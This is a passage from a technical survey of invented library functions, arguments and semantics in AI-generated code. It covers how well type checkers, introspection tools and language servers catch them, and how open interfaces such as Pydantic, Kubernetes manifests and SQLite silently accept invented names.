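Some of the researchers behind type-constrained decoding have since developed a method that doesn't require a new checker. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) take a half-written Rust program, close its open brackets, fill the gaps with placeholders that fit any type and give the result to the ordinary Rust compiler. They designed the transformation so that the compiler should reject a partial program only if no continuation could make it compile. The model then receives the compiler's explanation and can revise its code, whereas type-constrained decoding blocks a token without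 giving a reason. The method also works with commercial models whose token probabilities are not public. The researchers tested seven models on translating C into Rust and on writing code for libraries whose interfaces had recently changed, where outdated names are most likely. In most combinations of model and task, feedback during writing led to fewer compilation errors and more correct programs than feedback at the end.

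### How many invented features type checkers flag

Most programmers will run a type checker on finished code, and Miranda-Pena and colleagues measured how well that works. They used three sets of Python tasks that require libraries: DS-1000 (1,000 problems over seven data-science libraries), ODEX (79 libraries), and BigCodeBench (1,140 problems over 139 libraries). The code came from the six older models whose crash rates appear in the previous section. The researchers checked it using Mypy and Pyright with automatically generated stubs, and using their own docstring grammar. They also asked o3-mini, an OpenAI language model, whether each program would execute.

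The paper's summary gives a range of 8.1% to 40% for responses with invented features, but the detailed results for the three open models are lower, at 5.4% to 22.2%. The detailed results also give 8.1% as a share of GPT-4's errors on DS-1000, so the summary may mix shares of errors with shares of responses.

The next table gives the share of programs with invented features that each method flagged, from its lowest result on any model to its highest.

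| Method | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 39–85% | 26–71% | 14–44% |
| Mypy | 26–53% | 12–70% | 3–10% |
| Docstring grammar | 13–20% | 8–18% | 6–19% |
| o3-mini as judge | 26–78% | 2–34% | 14–50% |

The 14% to 85% range in the paper's summary covers only Pyright. Pyright did best on DS-1000 with code from Claude 3, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, flagging at least 75% of the programs with invented features. Mypy's very low figures on BigCodeBench may be partly because it skips functions without annotations by default, and BigCodeBench tasks ask for a function.

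Pyright also raised many false alarms. Only 28% of the GPT-3.5 programs it flagged on BigCodeBench contained an error. Since 22% of all GPT-3.5 programs there crashed, a flagged program was only slightly more likely than average to have an error. But on DS-1000, 95% of the Granite programs it flagged had an error. The paper reports almost perfect precision for invented features, but this figure seems to cover only programs already known to contain one, where a false alarm is impossible.

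### Flagged for the right reason

A type checker can flag a faulty program for a reason unrelated to the fault. Miranda-Pena and colleagues therefore inspected 600 cases by hand, 200 from each benchmark. They recorded whether Mypy or Pyright had flagged the program, whether the warning was about the actual error, and whether a better static check could plausibly have found it. Two annotators labelled a third of the cases and agreed well.

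| Share of inspected cases | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| Flagged for the right reason | 37.6% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| Within reach of a static check | 77.0% | 70.5% | 48.5% |

On ODEX, only about one flag in five pointed at the real problem, so the 14% to 85% range overstates how often a type checker finds the invented feature itself. Many of the other flags came from Python's `datetime` library, where a module and a class inside it share a name and the checkers mishandled the way programs import them. A programmer or an agent that follows such a warning will edit a line that was fine.

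The researchers treat the last row, 48.5% to 77%, as the ceiling for static checks, though it is the annotators' judgement and not a proven limit. On BigCodeBench, the ceiling reflects the benchmark more than it reflects type checkers. The annotators traced 52% of the BigCodeBench cases to vague instructions, faulty tests or tests that accepted only one of several correct solutions. Only about 48% came from a fault in the generated code alone, which nearly matches the ceiling. On DS-1000, where the instructions are much longer, the corresponding share was 80% and the ceiling 77%. If static checks can in principle catch most of the faults that models commit, then closing the gap between 10% and 48.5% is mainly a matter of engineering.

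Most of that engineering concerns data flow, meaning what kind of value each variable holds at each point. On DS-1000, 57% of the cases required a checker to follow data flow, while for 15% a list of the library's functions, parameters and constants would have been enough. Data flow can be hard to follow in code that uses pandas, a library for tables. Selecting one column of a table gives a Series, while selecting two gives a smaller table, called a DataFrame, and only a DataFrame has a `merge` method. In `data[columns].merge(other)`, `merge` exists if `columns` holds a list of names but not if it holds a single name, and the program may read that value from a file. Checkers also lost track of values inside small unnamed functions passed to operations such as `map` and `apply`.

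Better tracking wouldn't help where the declaration itself is too loose, as in the stub for NumPy's `random.choice`. Even a careful stub might not have caught the list of pairs, because Python's ordinary list type doesn't specify how many dimensions the data has. The docstring grammar missed the invented `CountVectorizer` argument because a grammar of this kind can't account for what an earlier line imported. Mündler and colleagues needed something stronger than a grammar for much the same reason, since the type of `num` depends on an earlier line.

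All these percentages leave out inventions that cause no error, because the study identifies invented features by their run-time errors. It therefore misses invented arguments that a library silently ignores and invented methods on lines that no test runs. Omitting the ignored arguments probably makes type checkers look more effective than they are, because functions that accept any argument are usually declared that way, so a type checker wouldn't report the invented ones. Omitting the untested lines understates the value of type checkers, since their main advantage over tests is finding errors on lines that nobody has run.

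### Asking the installed library

A checker can load the installed library and list its contents, a technique called introspection, instead of relying on stubs, which can be incomplete or describe another version. *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool for five popular Python libraries. It imports each library, records the names of its public functions and some common methods, and compares every call in the generated code with those names. Of 200 snippets, 161 were faulty. The tool flagged 141 of them (87.6% recall) and no correct snippets (100% precision).

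These figures are far better than those for Mypy and Pyright, but the tests were very different. Miranda-Pena and colleagues also used introspection to collect the material for their grammar, but the grammar flagged at most 20% of invented features. Some of the difference comes from the grammar's limitations, but much of it is probably due to the snippets. Khati and colleagues generated their snippets with GPT-5 and curated the faulty ones to match the categories their tool targets. Of the 161 faulty snippets, 48 lacked an import and 110 had a mistyped function name, such as `pd.read_exel` for `pd.read_excel`. Such misspellings are easy to catch by checking against a list of names. Models more often invent correctly spelled names, such as `trimmed_mean`, and use them on objects whose type the checker must first infer.

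The paper uses invented parameters to explain why the tool is needed, but none of the three categories in its test set covers them. It reports no results for Mypy or Pyright on the same snippets, so it can't show that introspection works better than stubs. The tool also missed some errors that a complete list of names should be enough to catch, such as `plt.plotx`, and found only 72% of the faults involving Matplotlib.

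The perfect precision rests on only 39 correct snippets. The tool flagged none of them, so its true false-alarm rate may well be close to zero, but it could still be as high as about 7%. Faulty code made up 80% of the test set but would be much rarer in practice. If 5% of snippets contained an invented name, and the tool found 87.6% of those and wrongly flagged 7% of the rest, only about four in ten of its warnings would be right.

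Introspection is also risky in practice, because the tool has to import a library to list its contents, and importing a Python package runs its code. This is harmless for NumPy, but if an attacker has registered malware under a package name that models tend to invent, the check itself would run it.

Checking names against a published specification avoids this. In *Hallucination Inspector*, Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models update 51 pieces of code that used outdated functions, then checked names in the results against the official description of Android's programming interface. Their tool raised no false alarms and found 73% of the hallucinated cases from one model and 90% from the other. GPT-5-mini, judging the same code, found 67% and 56%, and between a third and a half of the cases it flagged were false alarms. The tool's misses were mostly arguments of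 the wrong type and badly formed callbacks (functions that a program hands over for Android to call later).

Code can use only real names and still be wrong, as the researchers' own example shows. A model had used an audio constant called `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which doesn't exist. The researchers suggest calling `setUsage` with a real constant such as `CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC`. Android represents such constants as integers, so a name check and the Java compiler would both accept the call. But `CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC` is meant for another method, `setContentType`. Its value is 2, which means a voice call in `setUsage`.

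### Agents with compilers and language servers

The models that Miranda-Pena and colleagues studied are old, and programmers now mostly use agents that can run tools. Access to a compiler helps most with the errors that a compiler can detect. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) reports that this access cut the number of solutions with errors from 948 to 334. Undefined references, where the code uses something that the compiler or linker can't find, fell by 86.8%, more than any other kind of error.

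An agent can also look up a name before using it. Code editors do this through a language server, a program that analyses a project and reports details such as where a function is defined or which methods an object has. Microsoft introduced a standard protocol that lets many editors use the same server for a language. Developers have begun to give agents access to language servers too. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) has six tools for looking up names and recognises more than 30 file extensions. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes similar tools for an agent that works on whole code repositories.

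According to *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026), agents that have access to a language server but are free to choose their tools rarely query it. They search the project's text with `grep`, a standard search command. The paper's leading hypothesis is that training data contains many examples of people typing `grep` and almost none of people sending requests to a language server.

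A text search is good enough for catching an invented name that occurs nowhere in the project or its libraries, because it finds nothing. It misleads when the name exists but belongs to something else, because an agent could easily take the match as confirmation. Tileria and colleagues found that calls to methods the object doesn't have outnumbered simple inventions by about two to one. Some of those methods existed nowhere, but others were real methods of a different class, which a text search would find. A language server can look up the methods of the specific object, provided that it can work out the object's type. In Python the server is often Pyright itself, so it can't list the methods of an object of type `Any`, and the agent has to go back to searching text.

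Even when an agent does respond to every warning, fewer warnings need not mean better code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared ten ways of improving generated code, giving each the same number of model calls. One method repeatedly gave the model warnings from a static analyser, which checked for poor style and structure rather than type errors. Compared with generating several programs and picking the best, this method did better only on the analyser's own count of issues, and a language model acting as judge rated its code lower for every model tested.

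## Invented names that raise no error

A program can contain an invented name and still run without a visible error and pass all its tests. The program may never reach the line that uses the name, or it may reach the line and raise an error that the surrounding code catches and discards. The software that receives the name may also accept it without raising an error and do nothing with it.

### Unreached lines and discarded errors

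A rare branch can hide an invented method for a long time:

```python
def pay(card, amount):
    if amount > 10_000:
        card.request_manual_review()
    return card.charge(amount)
```

Suppose `card` has a `charge` method but no `request_manual_review`. Payments up to 10,000 go through, but the code crashes on the first larger one. A type checker with access to the type of `card` would find the mistake in advance, and so would a test with a payment over 10,000.

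A guard that looks like a safety measure can remove even the crash:

```python
    if hasattr(card, "request_manual_review"):
        card.request_manual_review()
```

`hasattr` returns false for the invented method, so large payments are never reviewed and no payment causes an error. Mypy also accepts the guarded call, because it treats the `hasattr` test as evidence that the method exists.

An exception handler can hide an invented name on a line that runs every time:

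```python
def exchange_rate(client, currency):
    try:
        return client.latest_rate(currency)
    except Exception:
        return 1.0
```

The programmer wants a fallback for when the network is down. But `except Exception` catches almost every error, including the `AttributeError` that Python raises if `client` has no `latest_rate` method. The function then returns 1.0 for every currency, and the program counts a Japanese yen as one euro. Requesting rates for two currencies would expose the problem, since both would be 1.0. If the handler caught only `ConnectionError`, the first call would crash with an error that includes the invented name.

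Programs often treat optional packages in a similar way. They try to import a fast package and, if that fails, import a slower one from the standard library. If the fast package is invented, the program always uses the slow one and gives correct results, so nobody has much reason to investigate.

### An option that nothing reads

The `connect` function below takes in an invented name without raising any error at all:

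```python
def connect(host, **options):
    timeout = options.get("timeout", 30)
    return open_connection(host, timeout)

connect("db.example.com", time_out=5)
```

The two asterisks make Python gather any keyword arguments the function doesn't name into a dictionary. For this call, the dictionary is `{"time_out": 5}`. The next line looks for the key `"timeout"`, doesn't find it and falls back on 30. Nothing reads `time_out`. The caller expects the program to give up after five seconds, but it will wait up to 30.

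An open interface accepts arguments or fields it does not define, and a closed one rejects them. Silent acceptance happens when a program takes in an invented name without raising an error, usually by ignoring it. In this example, silent acceptance also depends on the default value. If `connect` had read `options["timeout"]`, which has no fallback, the call would have failed with a `KeyError`.

A test against a server that answers in 20 milliseconds passes whether the timeout is 5 seconds, 30 seconds or infinite. The difference shows only when the server is slow. If it answers after ten seconds, the program the caller intended would report a timeout, but the actual one returns a normal result.

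The difference matters most during an outage. Suppose a service has 20 workers, each waiting for a database that doesn't respond. With a five-second limit, the service can get through four requests a second, but with a 30-second limit it gets through only two every three seconds.

A program can ignore a timeout option for years without anyone noticing, because timeouts matter mainly when something goes wrong. The same is true of options for retries, size limits, certificate checks and trial runs. If a program ignores an option with a visible effect, such as a chart's title, somebody will probably notice.

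A type checker reports no error in the call to `connect`. Without an annotation on `**options`, it accepts any keyword with any value. With `**options: int`, it would report `time_out="5"` because the value isn't an integer, but it would still accept any name. It also can't link the call to the line that reads the option, because `"timeout"` on that line is just a string.

Some functions with a catch-all parameter still reject unknown arguments. Matplotlib's `plot` function, for example, takes arbitrary keyword arguments but passes them to a line object that rejects unknown properties. The call `plot(x, y, colr="red")` therefore gets past a type checker but fails as soon as it runs.

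### Misspelt attributes in PyTorch

In Python, reading an attribute that doesn't exist normally raises an error but, as the Python Wiki points out, assigning to a misspelt one creates a new attribute on the object.

PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, stores a network's adjustable numbers in arrays called tensors. Developers who adapt an existing network to a new task often freeze most of it, so that training changes only the last part. PyTorch's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017) freezes a network by setting an attribute on each tensor:

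```python
for param in model.parameters():
    param.requires_grad = False
```

In the forum thread *Require_grad vs requires_grad*, a user trying to freeze some layers had written `require_grad` instead of `requires_grad`. The program ran, but when the user checked `requires_grad`, it was still true for those layers. A reply explained that no error had appeared because programmers can set any attribute on a tensor.

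Another user, in *How to confirm freezing is working?*, wrote `required_grad`. Training ran normally and printed its usual progress reports. The user noticed the problem only by printing some of the network's numbers after each batch of data and seeing them change. The person who spotted the typo was surprised that PyTorch had not raised an error, and found that another version didn't raise one either.

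The correct name might well have crashed this user's program. The user was freezing the whole network, and according to the thread, some versions of PyTorch at the time raised an error when the training procedure received frozen tensors. On those versions, the invented name would run and the correct one would fail, so a person or an agent choosing by error messages would keep the invented one.

Willison's advice to run the code and watch it work helps little here unless the programmer knows what to check. Comparing the numbers before and after training is a good but imperfect test because, according to a reply in the same thread, correctly frozen numbers can still move if the training procedure has momentum left over from earlier steps. Reading `requires_grad` back, as the first user did, is more direct.

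People made both mistakes, and a capable model will rarely misspell such a common name. An easier mistake to make is using the real name on the wrong object. The line `model.requires_grad = False` looks like a shortcut for the loop, but it only adds a new attribute to the network object and doesn't freeze any parameters.

A type checker that can identify `param` as a tensor will report both users' misspellings, even though no run of the program would, because neither name is among a tensor's declared attributes. Matplotlib's `colr` gets past a static check but causes an error when the program runs. Neither method catches the mistake with `connect`.

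### Option objects in JavaScript and TypeScript

JavaScript functions often take their options as a single object, and reading a property that the object doesn't have gives the value `undefined` instead of an error. The TypeScript handbook gives the example of a function that builds a square from an optional `color` and `width`:

```typescript
createSquare({ colour: "red", width: 100 });
```

In plain JavaScript, this doesn't set the colour as the caller expects. The function reads `color`, gets `undefined` and uses its default. In the handbook's example, the default is red, the same colour the caller requested, so the square comes out right and a test that checks its colour would pass. A caller who requested blue would also get red. A test can reveal the mistake only if it uses a colour other than the default.

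TypeScript's basic rule would allow this call, because an object fits a type if it has the right properties, even if it also has others. According to the handbook, one could call the program correctly typed. But an unknown property is probably a mistake, so the compiler also checks for unknown properties in objects written directly in the call. It reports `colour` and suggests `color`.

The check no longer applies if the programmer stores the object in a variable first:

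```typescript
const options = { colour: "blue", width: 100 };
createSquare(options);
```

This version compiles because `options` and the expected type have `width` in common. If `colour` were the only property, the compiler would report an error again. Programmers can also switch off the check for one object by asserting that it has the expected type, or for a whole type by allowing extra properties of any name. But storing options in a variable is ordinary style, and a programmer who does it for readability may not realise that it removes a check.

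An invented option can seem plausible because a similar tool has it. Browsers have a built-in function, `fetch`, that requests data from a web address. It has no `timeout` option, but Axios, a popular alternative, does. In JavaScript, `fetch(url, { timeout: 5000 })` raises no error and sets no time limit.

### Settings files, manifests and queries

Programs also read names from data, such as configuration files, where type checkers usually don't look. Pydantic is a Python library that checks incoming data against a declared list of fields. By default, according to Pydantic's *Configuration*, it ignores fields that are not on the list. A program that deletes old files might declare its settings like this:

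```python
class Cleanup(BaseModel):
    folder: str
    dry_run: bool = False

Cleanup.model_validate({"folder": "/backups", "dryrun": True})
```

Whoever wrote the last line expects the program only to list the files it would delete. Pydantic ignores `dryrun` and leaves `dry_run` at its default of false, so the program deletes the files. Printing the validated object before using it would reveal the mistake. Misspelling `folder` would have raised an error, because that field has no default. Pyright can report an unknown field in a direct call such as `Cleanup(folder="/backups", dryrun=True)`, but it doesn't check the keys of a dictionary or a settings file against the declared fields.

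Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, takes its instructions from files called manifests. The `replicas` field sets how many copies of a program should run. Kubernetes (2023) reports that before version 1.8, someone who wrote `replica: 1000` could cause an outage. The system ignored the unknown field, found no `replicas` and reset the number of copies to one. Counting the running copies or comparing the stored settings with the manifest would have revealed the mistake.

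Later versions check field names. The server's own check, stable since version 1.27, has three modes. `Strict` rejects a request with unknown fields, `Warn` accepts it with a warning, and `Ignore` doesn't check. The standard command-line tool, `kubectl`, uses `Strict`. If another program sends a request without choosing a mode, the server uses `Warn`. The warning is in the response header, so a program that doesn't read the header continues normally.

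lsierant (2026), in *Enable strict field validation for CustomObject API calls*, describes what this can do to tests. A project's end-to-end tests, which create real resources on a Kubernetes system, had silently ignored unknown fields, and this had hidden configuration errors. The proposed change switches the tests' requests to `Strict` and corrects several faulty manifests. A model that learned from the old manifests would have had every reason to think that they were right.

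Even `Strict` accepts invented annotations. Annotations are free-form pairs of names and values that any manifest can carry, and many add-ons read their settings from them. When an annotation is invented, the add-on it was meant to configure uses its default instead.

SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside other programs, gives an unknown name a new meaning instead of ignoring it. In standard SQL, the language for querying databases, double quotes mark the name of a column and single quotes mark text. SQLite reads a double-quoted name as text if it matches no column. Suppose a program adds up the column that the order script at the beginning invented:

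```sql
SELECT SUM("net_total") FROM orders;
```

The programmer expects the total value of all orders. SQLite finds no `net_total` column, so it treats the name as text, counts it as zero for each row and returns 0.0. Other queries can do more damage. `DELETE FROM orders WHERE "refunded_at" IS NOT NULL` looks as if it deletes only refunded orders. If the table has no `refunded_at` column, SQLite treats that name as text too, and because text is never null, it deletes every row in the table.

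Removing the double quotes reveals the problem, because SQLite then reports that the column doesn't exist. Selecting `"net_total"` on its own also reveals it, because every row shows the column's name instead of an amount. SQLite's command-line tool has rejected double-quoted names that match no column by default since version 3.41.0 (February 2023), but programs that use SQLite as a library may still accept them. The same query on the same data could therefore raise an error in the tool and none in the application.

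John (2022), a developer writing to a Python discussion group, reported that some tests had passed when they should have failed because of this rule. John could find no way to turn the rule off from Python, but Python 3.12 added one the following year.

### Why designers leave interfaces open

SQLite's designers followed Postel's Law, the software design principle "be liberal in what you accept". They also wanted compatibility with MySQL 3.x, then one of the most widely used databases, which allowed double quotes around text. The developer responsible now regrets the rule, and a comment in SQLite's source code calls it a "hack" and the attempt at compatibility "misguided". But SQLite can't drop the rule without breaking the many applications that rely on it.

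Systems that exchange data have a stronger reason to be open. Different machines often run different versions of the same software, and a newer program may send a field that an older server does not recognize. An open server can still act on the rest of the request, which a closed server would reject entirely. Likewise, if a program reads reports from an online weather service, Pydantic's default prevents a crash when the service adds a pollen field.

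This benefit is hard to separate from the risk. A field from next year's version and a field that a model made up are both missing from the older server's list, so the server has to treat them alike. Ignoring a field that would have made a small improvement is harmless, but ignoring one that was supposed to make a storage volume read-only may be disastrous.

Functions that wrap other functions are another reason. A programmer who wants to record every connection can write:

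```python
def logged_connect(host, **options):
    print("connecting to", host)
    return connect(host, **options)
```

When `connect` gains a new option, `logged_connect` supports it without any change. If `connect` rejected unknown options, an invented option would still cause an error, but one call deeper. Forwarding becomes dangerous when the last function in the chain also accepts unknown options.

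PyTorch lets users attach their own attributes to tensors, and its developers treat this as a feature. When one of the library's tools stopped supporting such attributes, PyTorch's *fix general attr on tensor for user-provided attributes* restored the support. Because PyTorch accepts `x.my_attr = 3.14`, it also accepts an assignment to `x.require_grad`, even though the real attribute is `requires_grad`.

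### What it costs to close an interface

The simplest remedy for `connect` is to name its option:

```python
def connect(host, timeout=30):
```

Python then raises a `TypeError` for `time_out`, and a type checker reports it too. This doesn't suit a wrapper that forwards dozens of options, because the programmer would have to list them all and update the list whenever the inner function changed.

Magiera (2022), in *PEP 692*, proposed a way to describe the options of such functions to a type checker, which became part of Python 3.12. The programmer lists the permitted names and their types in a `TypedDict`, a description of a dictionary with fixed keys:

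```python
class Options(TypedDict, total=False):
    timeout: float

def connect(host: str, **options: Unpack[Options]):
    timeout = options.get("timeout", 30)
    return open_connection(host, timeout)
```

The setting `total=False` lets callers omit any of the options. A type checker now reports `time_out=5` as an unknown argument. But Python doesn't enforce annotations when a program runs, so if nobody runs a type checker, the call behaves as it did before. *PEP 692*, which Python's steering council accepted, recommends explicit parameters for public functions where possible.

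A contributor to *Precise typing of kwargs but without a TypedDict* complained that typing kwargs with a `TypedDict` is verbose and makes programmers copy information that already exists elsewhere. No type checker warns them if they copy it wrongly. If a model writes the `TypedDict` for a wrapper and lists `time_out`, the checker will accept every call that uses the invented name. In the *PEP 692* discussion, another programmer wanted to type some arguments precisely and still allow others with any name, which the proposal did not permit.

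A class can list its allowed attributes in `__slots__`. Assigning to any other name then raises an `AttributeError`, according to Python's *__slots__* documentation. This also stops users from adding their own attributes to objects, so PyTorch could not restrict its tensors this way without breaking programs that rely on adding them.

Pydantic rejects unknown fields if `extra="forbid"` is set, either on a model or for a single validation call. This works well for configuration that the program's own developers write, but poorly for data from an outside service that may add fields at any time.

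Checking for unknown fields usually adds little computing overhead. Early tests in Kubernetes' *KEP-2885* (2021), the design document for server-side checking, suggested that it would make requests about 20% slower and use 25% to 30% more memory. Later measurements in the document showed a negligible slowdown for most requests, a slowdown of about 5% for one kind of update, and 10% to 20% more memory use for YAML manifests. The designers made strict checking optional to keep existing programs working, not because of the overhead.

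Many of the problems with closing an interface late come from code that already depends on its being open. When TypeScript 1.6 introduced stricter checks on option objects, its developers added a switch, *suppressExcessPropertyErrors*, to help people move older code to the new version. They advise against using it in modern projects. New software has no older code to support, so it can be strict from the start. I expect this to matter more as models write more of the calls.

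Even a closed interface has gaps:

| Interface | How to close it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Python keyword arguments | Name every parameter | Invented keys in a dictionary that the caller passes as one argument |
| Python attributes | Declare `__slots__` | New attributes on a subclass that doesn't declare its own |
| TypeScript option objects | Write the object directly in the call | Any name, if the type allows extra properties |
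| Pydantic models | Set `extra="forbid"` | Unknown fields in a nested model that keeps the default |
| Kubernetes manifests | Use `Strict` | Invented annotations, and fields of custom resources that allow any name |
| SQLite queries | Turn off double-quoted text | Column names in single quotes, which any SQL database reads as text |

### Why error counts miss these inventions

Studies that identify invented names by their error messages, as Miranda-Pena and colleagues do, can't count the ones that raise no error. In one of their examples, the code passes an argument called `suffixes` to the function that creates a pandas table, but that argument belongs to the function that merges two tables. The study could count this mistake because pandas rejects unknown arguments when it creates a table. If the function had ignored `suffixes`, the study would have missed the same mistake.

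An error count therefore depends on the library as well as the model. Suppose a model invents an argument in 5% of its calls, whichever library it uses. Researchers will count five inventions per 100 calls with a library that rejects every unknown argument, but only two with a library that ignores 60% of them. The second library will look easier for the model, although the model invents arguments equally often with both.

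The true rate may be higher for open interfaces. Programmers tend to fix code that crashes before they publish it, but an argument that the library ignores can stay in public code for years, where models may learn it. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by comparing the names in public code with the names each library reads.

When a program ignores an invented option, counting failed tests instead of errors reveals the mistake only if a test depends on that option. This method also misclassifies the mistake, since the scheme of Tian and colleagues would class it as a logic deviation.

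The strict modes offer an easy way to measure the invented names that error counts miss. Researchers could have models write Kubernetes manifests and submit each one twice, once with `Ignore` and once with `Strict`. A manifest that passes only with `Ignore` most likely contains a field that Kubernetes would have silently dropped, but `Strict` also rejects duplicate fields, so researchers would need to exclude those cases. The same comparison works for Pydantic with extra fields forbidden and for SQLite with double-quoted strings disabled. Some of the rejected names would be outdated rather than invented, so researchers would also have to check them against older versions.

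Python functions such as `connect` have no strict mode. For these, researchers would have to compare every generated call with a list of the options that each function reads, including those it passes to other functions. They could draft the list from the documentation, but an undocumented option may still work, so they would have to check doubtful cases in the source code.

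## Real names with fabricated semantics

A complete list of the options a function reads would expose `time_out`, but it wouldn't help with the function below, because every name in it is real. The function should take five readings from a sensor, half a second apart, and return their sample standard deviation, a measure of their spread.

```python
import time
import numpy as np

def spread(sensor):
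    readings = []
    for _ in range(5):
        readings.append(sensor.read())
        time.sleep(500)
    return np.std(readings)
```

Python's `time.sleep` takes its argument in seconds, so each pause lasts over eight minutes. By default, NumPy's `std` divides by the number of readings, whereas the sample standard deviation divides by one less. For readings of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, `std` returns 2.83 instead of 3.16. Somebody will notice the pauses on the first run, but the wrong standard deviation will probably go undetected.

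Both mistakes are fabricated semantics, one from a false belief about a unit and the other from a false belief about a default value. The belief could also be about the order of a function's results, a protocol rule or the meaning of a column. Such beliefs are often true elsewhere. For example, JavaScript's `setTimeout` counts in milliseconds, and the `std` method in pandas computes the sample standard deviation by default.

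### Telling a false belief from a slip

In an ordinary logic error, the programmer has the facts about the library, format or data right but puts the steps together wrongly. One way to tell fabricated semantics from a logic error is to look for a false statement about the library, format or data that would make the code correct if it were true. The code that pauses too long, for example, would be correct if `time.sleep` counted in milliseconds instead of seconds. This criterion extends Miranda-Pena and colleagues' definition from imagined functions to imagined behaviour.

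*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) proposes a different test. Code is hallucinated if even a perfect debugger could not fix it without changing what it is grounded in. A quicksort with a wrong boundary is an ordinary error, because the algorithm exists and only the boundary has to change, but an import of a non-existent module is a hallucination, because debugging cannot make the module exist.

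Neither test always gives a clear answer. In an example from *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (Zhuo, He and colleagues, 2025), a model was completing a method that finds the point farthest from a reference point, which requires the length of each vector. The generated code used `np.abs`, which removes the minus sign from each coordinate. For the vector (−3, 4), the length is 5, but `np.abs` gives (3, 4). The code would be right if `np.abs` returned lengths, so this looks like fabricated semantics. But `np.abs` does return the length if the program stores each point as a complex number, so the mistake may have been about the data rather than the function. I would count it as fabricated semantics either way. Dasu and colleagues would treat it as an error if the function could meet the requirement under some reading, and as a hallucination if the model's output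 describes the function as doing something it doesn't do. Under their rule, adding the comment `# vector lengths` could change the classification without changing what the program does.

Suppose a manager asks for the ten largest orders, meaning the most valuable, and the code returns the ten with the most items. This mistake falls outside fabricated semantics because every function and column does what the code assumes, and the false belief is about what the manager wanted. Somebody has to ask the manager, since no manual or data file will reveal the mistake.

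In a third example, the code alone can't settle the question:

```python
total = 0
for day in range(1, days_in_month):
    total += sales[day]
```

The loop leaves out the last day of the month because Python's `range` stops before its second argument. The model may have treated `range` as including both ends, as similar constructs in R and MATLAB do, or it may have had the rule right and left out a `+ 1`. The program's text and its behaviour on every input are the same in both cases, so evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a comment or the model's other uses of `range`. If those other uses are correct, a slip is more likely.

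Dasu and colleagues gave 17 open-weight models 270 requests that no correct program could satisfy as stated and 91 solvable ones. Of the 2,542 responses that contained hallucinations, 43% had code that would run and used only real packages and functions, but included a false claim in a comment, a name or the explanation. Most of the requests were impossible by design, so this share doesn't carry over to everyday programming.

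Most research does not separate fabricated semantics from slips and misread requests. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (2025) sorts hallucinations by the observable error instead of the cause, and *CodeTD* (2026) counts every functionally incorrect program as a hallucination. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that only a small proportion of the studies it covers explicitly name hallucination as the cause of a bug. I therefore know of no good estimate of how common fabricated semantics is. The available figures count wrong function choices, unfaithful scripts and failed repairs, all of which include some slips and misread requests.

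### Right type, wrong value

A type checker misses the long pauses for the same reason that it misses cents treated as euros: the right and the wrong value are both numbers. If it accepts `time.sleep(0.5)`, it will accept `time.sleep(500)` too. The same number means very different things in different languages:

| Call | Delay |
|---|---|
| Python: `time.sleep(500)` | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
| JavaScript: `setTimeout(task, 500)` | Half a second |
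| Go: `time.Sleep(500)` | 500 nanoseconds |

Go has a separate type for durations, so a program can't pass an ordinary integer variable to `Sleep`. But the compiler automatically converts a bare number such as 500 to that type, so the call in the table compiles.

Code can also get the order of returned values wrong. Python programs usually store an image as an array whose `shape` gives the height before the width. If the code swaps them, a type checker won't catch the error because both are integers, and a test with a square image will still pass.

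### How models misuse real functions

Zhuo and colleagues measured how often models choose a real function for the wrong purpose. They sampled 3,000 library functions in Python and 3,000 in Java from code on GitHub. In each snippet they hid either the function's name or its arguments and had StarCoder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and the 2024 version of GitHub Copilot fill the gap, which produced 36,000 completions. Two of the researchers reviewed a large sample of the completions that differed from the human original and judged what, if anything, was wrong with each. The ranges below cover all three models and both languages.

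| Verdict | Function names | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Intent misuse: a real function or argument that doesn't fit the purpose | 20.5–30.4% | 4.0–7.4% |
| Hallucination: an invented function or argument | 26.8–40.9% | 23.0–43.3% |
| Missing item: a necessary call or argument left out | 3.0–12.5% | 13.0–29.0% |
| Redundancy: an unnecessary call or argument | 5.3–12.0% | 6.3–14.8% |
| Acceptable after all | 16.9–32.5% | 20.0–43.0% |

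Intent misuse, which includes the `np.abs` example, is the closest match to fabricated semantics, but the other kinds overlap with it. A missing argument may reflect a wrong assumption about its default. In one Java example, a model called `initialize()` after `loadNow()`, which already initialises. The extra call did no harm, but it probably reflected a wrong assumption about `loadNow()`.

These are shares of the completions that differed from the original. Combined with the paper's match rates, they imply that roughly 3% to 15% of all function-name completions were intent misuses, if the labelled cases are typical. The models are old and two of them are small, so current rates are probably lower.

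The low figures for arguments may be misleading because nobody ran the code and the annotators saw only a snippet. They could tell that `np.abs` was the wrong function for finding a distance, but a wrong unit in an argument often looks reasonable.

### Test scripts that ran but tested something else

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (Kozyreva and Hoque, 2026) compared how often generated scripts ran with how often they did what the instructions required. PKCS#1 v1.5 is a widely used format for digital signatures. The signer computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the message and puts it in a block with a fixed layout: the bytes 00 and 01, at least eight padding bytes of FF, another 00, and then the hash with a label for the hash method. The block must be exactly as long as the key. Software that checks these blocks carelessly may accept a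 forged signature, so testers feed it malformed blocks.

The researchers wrote the format down as a grammar with 20 rules and 8 constraints. A program then made 1,500 altered versions, for example by deleting a field, swapping two values or reversing a "greater than". For each version, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano had to write a Python script that generated test messages following the altered grammar. Of the 1,500 scripts, 1,442 ran at the first attempt and 55 more ran after repair, for a total of 99.8%. But only 262 scripts, or 17.5%, faithfully followed the altered grammar.

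| What the script did | Scripts |
|---|---|
| Followed the altered grammar | 262 |
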